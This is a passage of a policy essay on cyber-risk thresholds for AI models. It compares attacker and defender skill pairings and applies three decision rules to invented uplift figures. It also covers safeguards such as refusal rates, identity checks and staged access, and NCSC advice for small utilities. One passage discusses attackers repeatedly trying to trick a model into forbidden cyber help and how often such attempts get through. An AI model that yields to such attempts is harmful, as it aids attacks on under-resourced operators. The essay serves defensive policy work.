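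A developer's threshold can't do much about the most capable states, which run their own models. But at least some skilled attackers still choose commercial services, where the developer can see and ban them. The espionage group in Anthropic's records, for example, used Claude. Ransomware gangs have even less reason than espionage groups to build their own models.

A trial that measured only success rates would also miss most of the uplift to professionals, because their success rate without AI is already high. Researchers could instead give a professional team one day to attack copies of 50 utilities, and count how many it disrupts with and without AI. A rise from 4 utilities to 40 would be a clear warning, even if each attack were no more likely to succeed.

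### Novices against strong defenders

Thresholds that refer to hardened targets come closest to this pairing, though most describe a model acting alone rather than a novice using one. That difference is shrinking as agents need less help.

The case for basing a threshold on novices attacking professional security teams is that almost every success would be new, because an amateur has practically no chance of getting into a large bank or power company today. Researchers would therefore not have to argue about the baseline. One success could also do more damage than hundreds of break-ins at small utilities. And if novices can beat a professional security team, they can almost certainly beat a low-skill defender, such as a clerk.

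The last point is also the main problem, because the warning comes late. By the time a novice can get past professionals, small operators may have been exposed for months or years. Supporters can answer that a late threshold is appropriate for the strictest measures, such as holding back a release, as long as something else protects small operators in the meantime. However, none of the thresholds in the table clearly provides that protection.

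"Hardened" is also a vague term, and the Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice. Developers could refer to a published standard instead. The NCSC does something like this when it singles out networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a British certification for basic protections. A developer could define one threshold for victims below that standard and another for victims well above it.

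Strong defenders are also the people most likely to use AI well, so net uplift could be negative for them even while it is positive for the clerk. A developer that tested only strong defenders would then conclude that its model made everyone safer. Results from unattended networks such as Zero Energy can overstate the risk to strong defenders, who would normally have somebody responding to an attack.

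| Pairing | Harm it captures | Harm it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Novice against novice | Many small outages through the year | One very large incident |
| Expert against novice | Outages at many small operators at once | Attacks by people who previously couldn't attack anyone |
| Novice against expert | A large incident caused by an amateur | Earlier attacks on small operators |
| Expert against expert | Espionage and sabotage at major institutions | Almost everything that happens to small operators |

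### Three rules applied to the same results

Suppose researchers test one model in all four pairings and get the results below. The numbers are invented, and for now the number of attempts is the same with and without AI.

| Attacker and defender | Success, neither has AI | Success, both have AI | Attempts a year | Damage per success | Change in yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, novice | 20% | 32% | 10,000 | $40,000 | +$48 million |
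| Expert, novice | 80% | 84% | 1,000 | $500,000 | +$20 million |
| Novice, expert | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2,000 | $5 million | +$100 million |
| Expert, expert | 10% | 8% | 500 | $20 million | −$200 million |

The developer could apply any of three rules:

1. **The worst pairing decides.** If net uplift is above 10 percentage points in any pairing, only vetted users get the model.
2. **Each pairing has its own threshold and response.** More than 10 points for novices against novices triggers support for small operators and closer monitoring of accounts. More than 5 points for experts against novices triggers a search for accounts that attack many victims at once. More than half a point against expert defenders, whoever attacks, restricts the model's strongest cyber features to vetted users.
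3. **Expected harm decides.** If total yearly harm rises by more than $100 million, only vetted users get the model.

They lead to three different decisions.

| Rule | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pairing | Novices against novices is 12 points up | Vetted users only |
| Separate thresholds | Novices are over the limit against both kinds of defender | Public release without the strongest cyber features, plus support for small operators |
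| Expected harm | Total harm falls by $32 million | Public release with no new restrictions |

The worst-pairing rule is simple and leaves little room for argument, but it applies the same restriction regardless of the problem. Large companies would probably pass the vetting and keep the benefit, while the clerk, who has about an hour a week for security, might never apply. The worst pairing also depends on the measure. It is novices against novices in percentage points, but novices against experts as a ratio, with success rising elevenfold. Novices against experts also adds the most harm.

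The expected-harm rule comes closest to measuring what people care about. The Forum calls this type of rule a risk threshold and considers it the most direct measure, but difficult to use reliably. In the invented results, for example, large companies save $200 million, which more than offsets the extra losses elsewhere, but none of that money goes to the utilities that suffer 1,200 more break-ins. If the developer counts only the pairings where harm rises, the total is $168 million and the decision reverses.

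The overall result also depends on numbers that a trial doesn't measure. If AI led novices to make four times as many attempts on small operators, with the same success rates, yearly harm in that pairing would rise by $432 million instead of $48 million. The overall result would then change from a fall of $32 million to a rise of $352 million.

Separate thresholds let developers match their response to the problem, but they require more testing. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent would take about 930 contests per group, each against a professional security team, and nobody is likely to fund that. For that pairing, developers would have to rely on expert judgement and tests of AI agents attacking alone. They would save human trials for novices against novices, where detecting the 12-point rise takes about 206 contests per group.

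All three rules need a policy for uncertain results. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is cautious, but with a small trial nearly every model would be treated as having crossed. Suppose AI made no difference and attackers succeeded 20 percent of the time with or without it. With 100 contests per group, a typical confidence interval would run from −11 to +11 percentage points, so the developer could not rule out a 10-point rise. The policy makes more sense when the response is minor, such as extra monitoring, than when it is withdrawing a useful model. It would also give developers a reason to pay for bigger trials.

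Separate thresholds for each pairing are probably the best of the three options for now, with expected harm used to check whether the limits are sensible. Crossing the novice-against-novice threshold should lead to monitoring and support. The pairings that could produce a single huge incident are better grounds for restricting a release. These include experts against weak defenders when many victims could fail at once, and the threshold for that pairing should count victims per attacking team instead of using the success rate.

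### What a threshold can still trigger

A developer may still be able to release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a High model once it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical. The company responded mainly with safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber features.

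Safeguards have improved considerably. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, there would be about a 51 percent chance that at least one of eight would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may get the account flagged. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. That approach suits novices against novices fairly well, because a defender such as the clerk can ask ordinary questions without facing the restrictions placed on flagged accounts.

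After open models catch up, safeguards on commercial models protect less. They can still slow down novices who don't know how to run an open model, and commercial accounts leave records that investigators can use.

**Identity checks** make it harder for a banned attacker to open another account. They work best if the developer requires them only before risky tasks. Asking everyone to prove their identity before getting advice on passwords would put off clerks more than criminals. The NCSC has already seen attackers buy access from illegal resellers, so developers need to look for accounts that many people seem to be sharing as well as check identity at sign-up. A state agency or the utility's IT provider could vouch for the clerk, who may have no security credentials to show.

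Staged access gives defenders a head start. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the restriction. If open models are four to six months behind, the head start lasts about 17 to 26 weeks, which gives the clerk time for 17 to 26 hours of security work.

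Early access would help the utility more if it went to the company that makes the pump controls, or to one that monitors hundreds of utilities. A developer could require some of the organisations in the first group to serve small operators.

**Support for small operators** remains useful however many open models there are, because a closed login stops attackers whichever AI they use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments and AI companies to strengthen defences before offensive capability becomes widely available, and it includes poorly funded maintenance and recovery among the problems to fix. A threshold could turn this general aim into a commitment to fund a set amount of help when a test result passes a set level.

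The Accenture, Dragos and SANS programme costs roughly $20,000 per utility, so a budget of $48 million, equal to the added yearly harm in the invented results, would cover 2,400 utilities. That is about 1.5 percent of American water systems, so cheaper help would have to come first, such as finding exposed logins and getting vendors to secure them. There is also free material, such as the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, which, according to the technology news site DIGIT, gives sole traders and small organisations personalised advice on basic protections. The clerk would still need the time to use it and the authority to change the pump controls.

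### A response from outside the developers

On December 1, 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

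The NCSC extrapolated from a result on a hardened network to weaker ones, without waiting for a trial with novices or small operators. It concluded that the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. This is a reasonable way to handle missing evidence when the response is to ask people to check their defences, but it would be a weaker basis for banning a model.

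The advice has three priorities, and the water utility would have trouble with all of them.

| NCSC priority | At the water utility |
|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need it, and update the rest within hours | The vendor needs the remote login, and the clerk looks at the computers once a week |
| Replace or remove internet-facing systems that nobody can update, scan or monitor | The pump controls keep no logs, and the utility has no budget to replace them |
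| Strengthen everything else, with better logins, tested backups and practice at responding | Only the vendor has a copy of the pump settings |

The clerk can still use the advice by sending it to the vendor and asking for a second login check and a copy of the pump settings. The NCSC also suggests assuming that an old system may already be compromised until somebody replaces it. For the utility, that would mean making sure this week that the pumps can run by hand.

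Most small operators will probably never read the advice, because few businesses look to the NCSC for guidance. IT providers and equipment vendors are the most likely to act on it, and they could make the same change for hundreds of customers. A government can also pay for that work or require vendors to do it. Unlike a developer's threshold, these measures would also protect against attackers who use open models or no AI at all.
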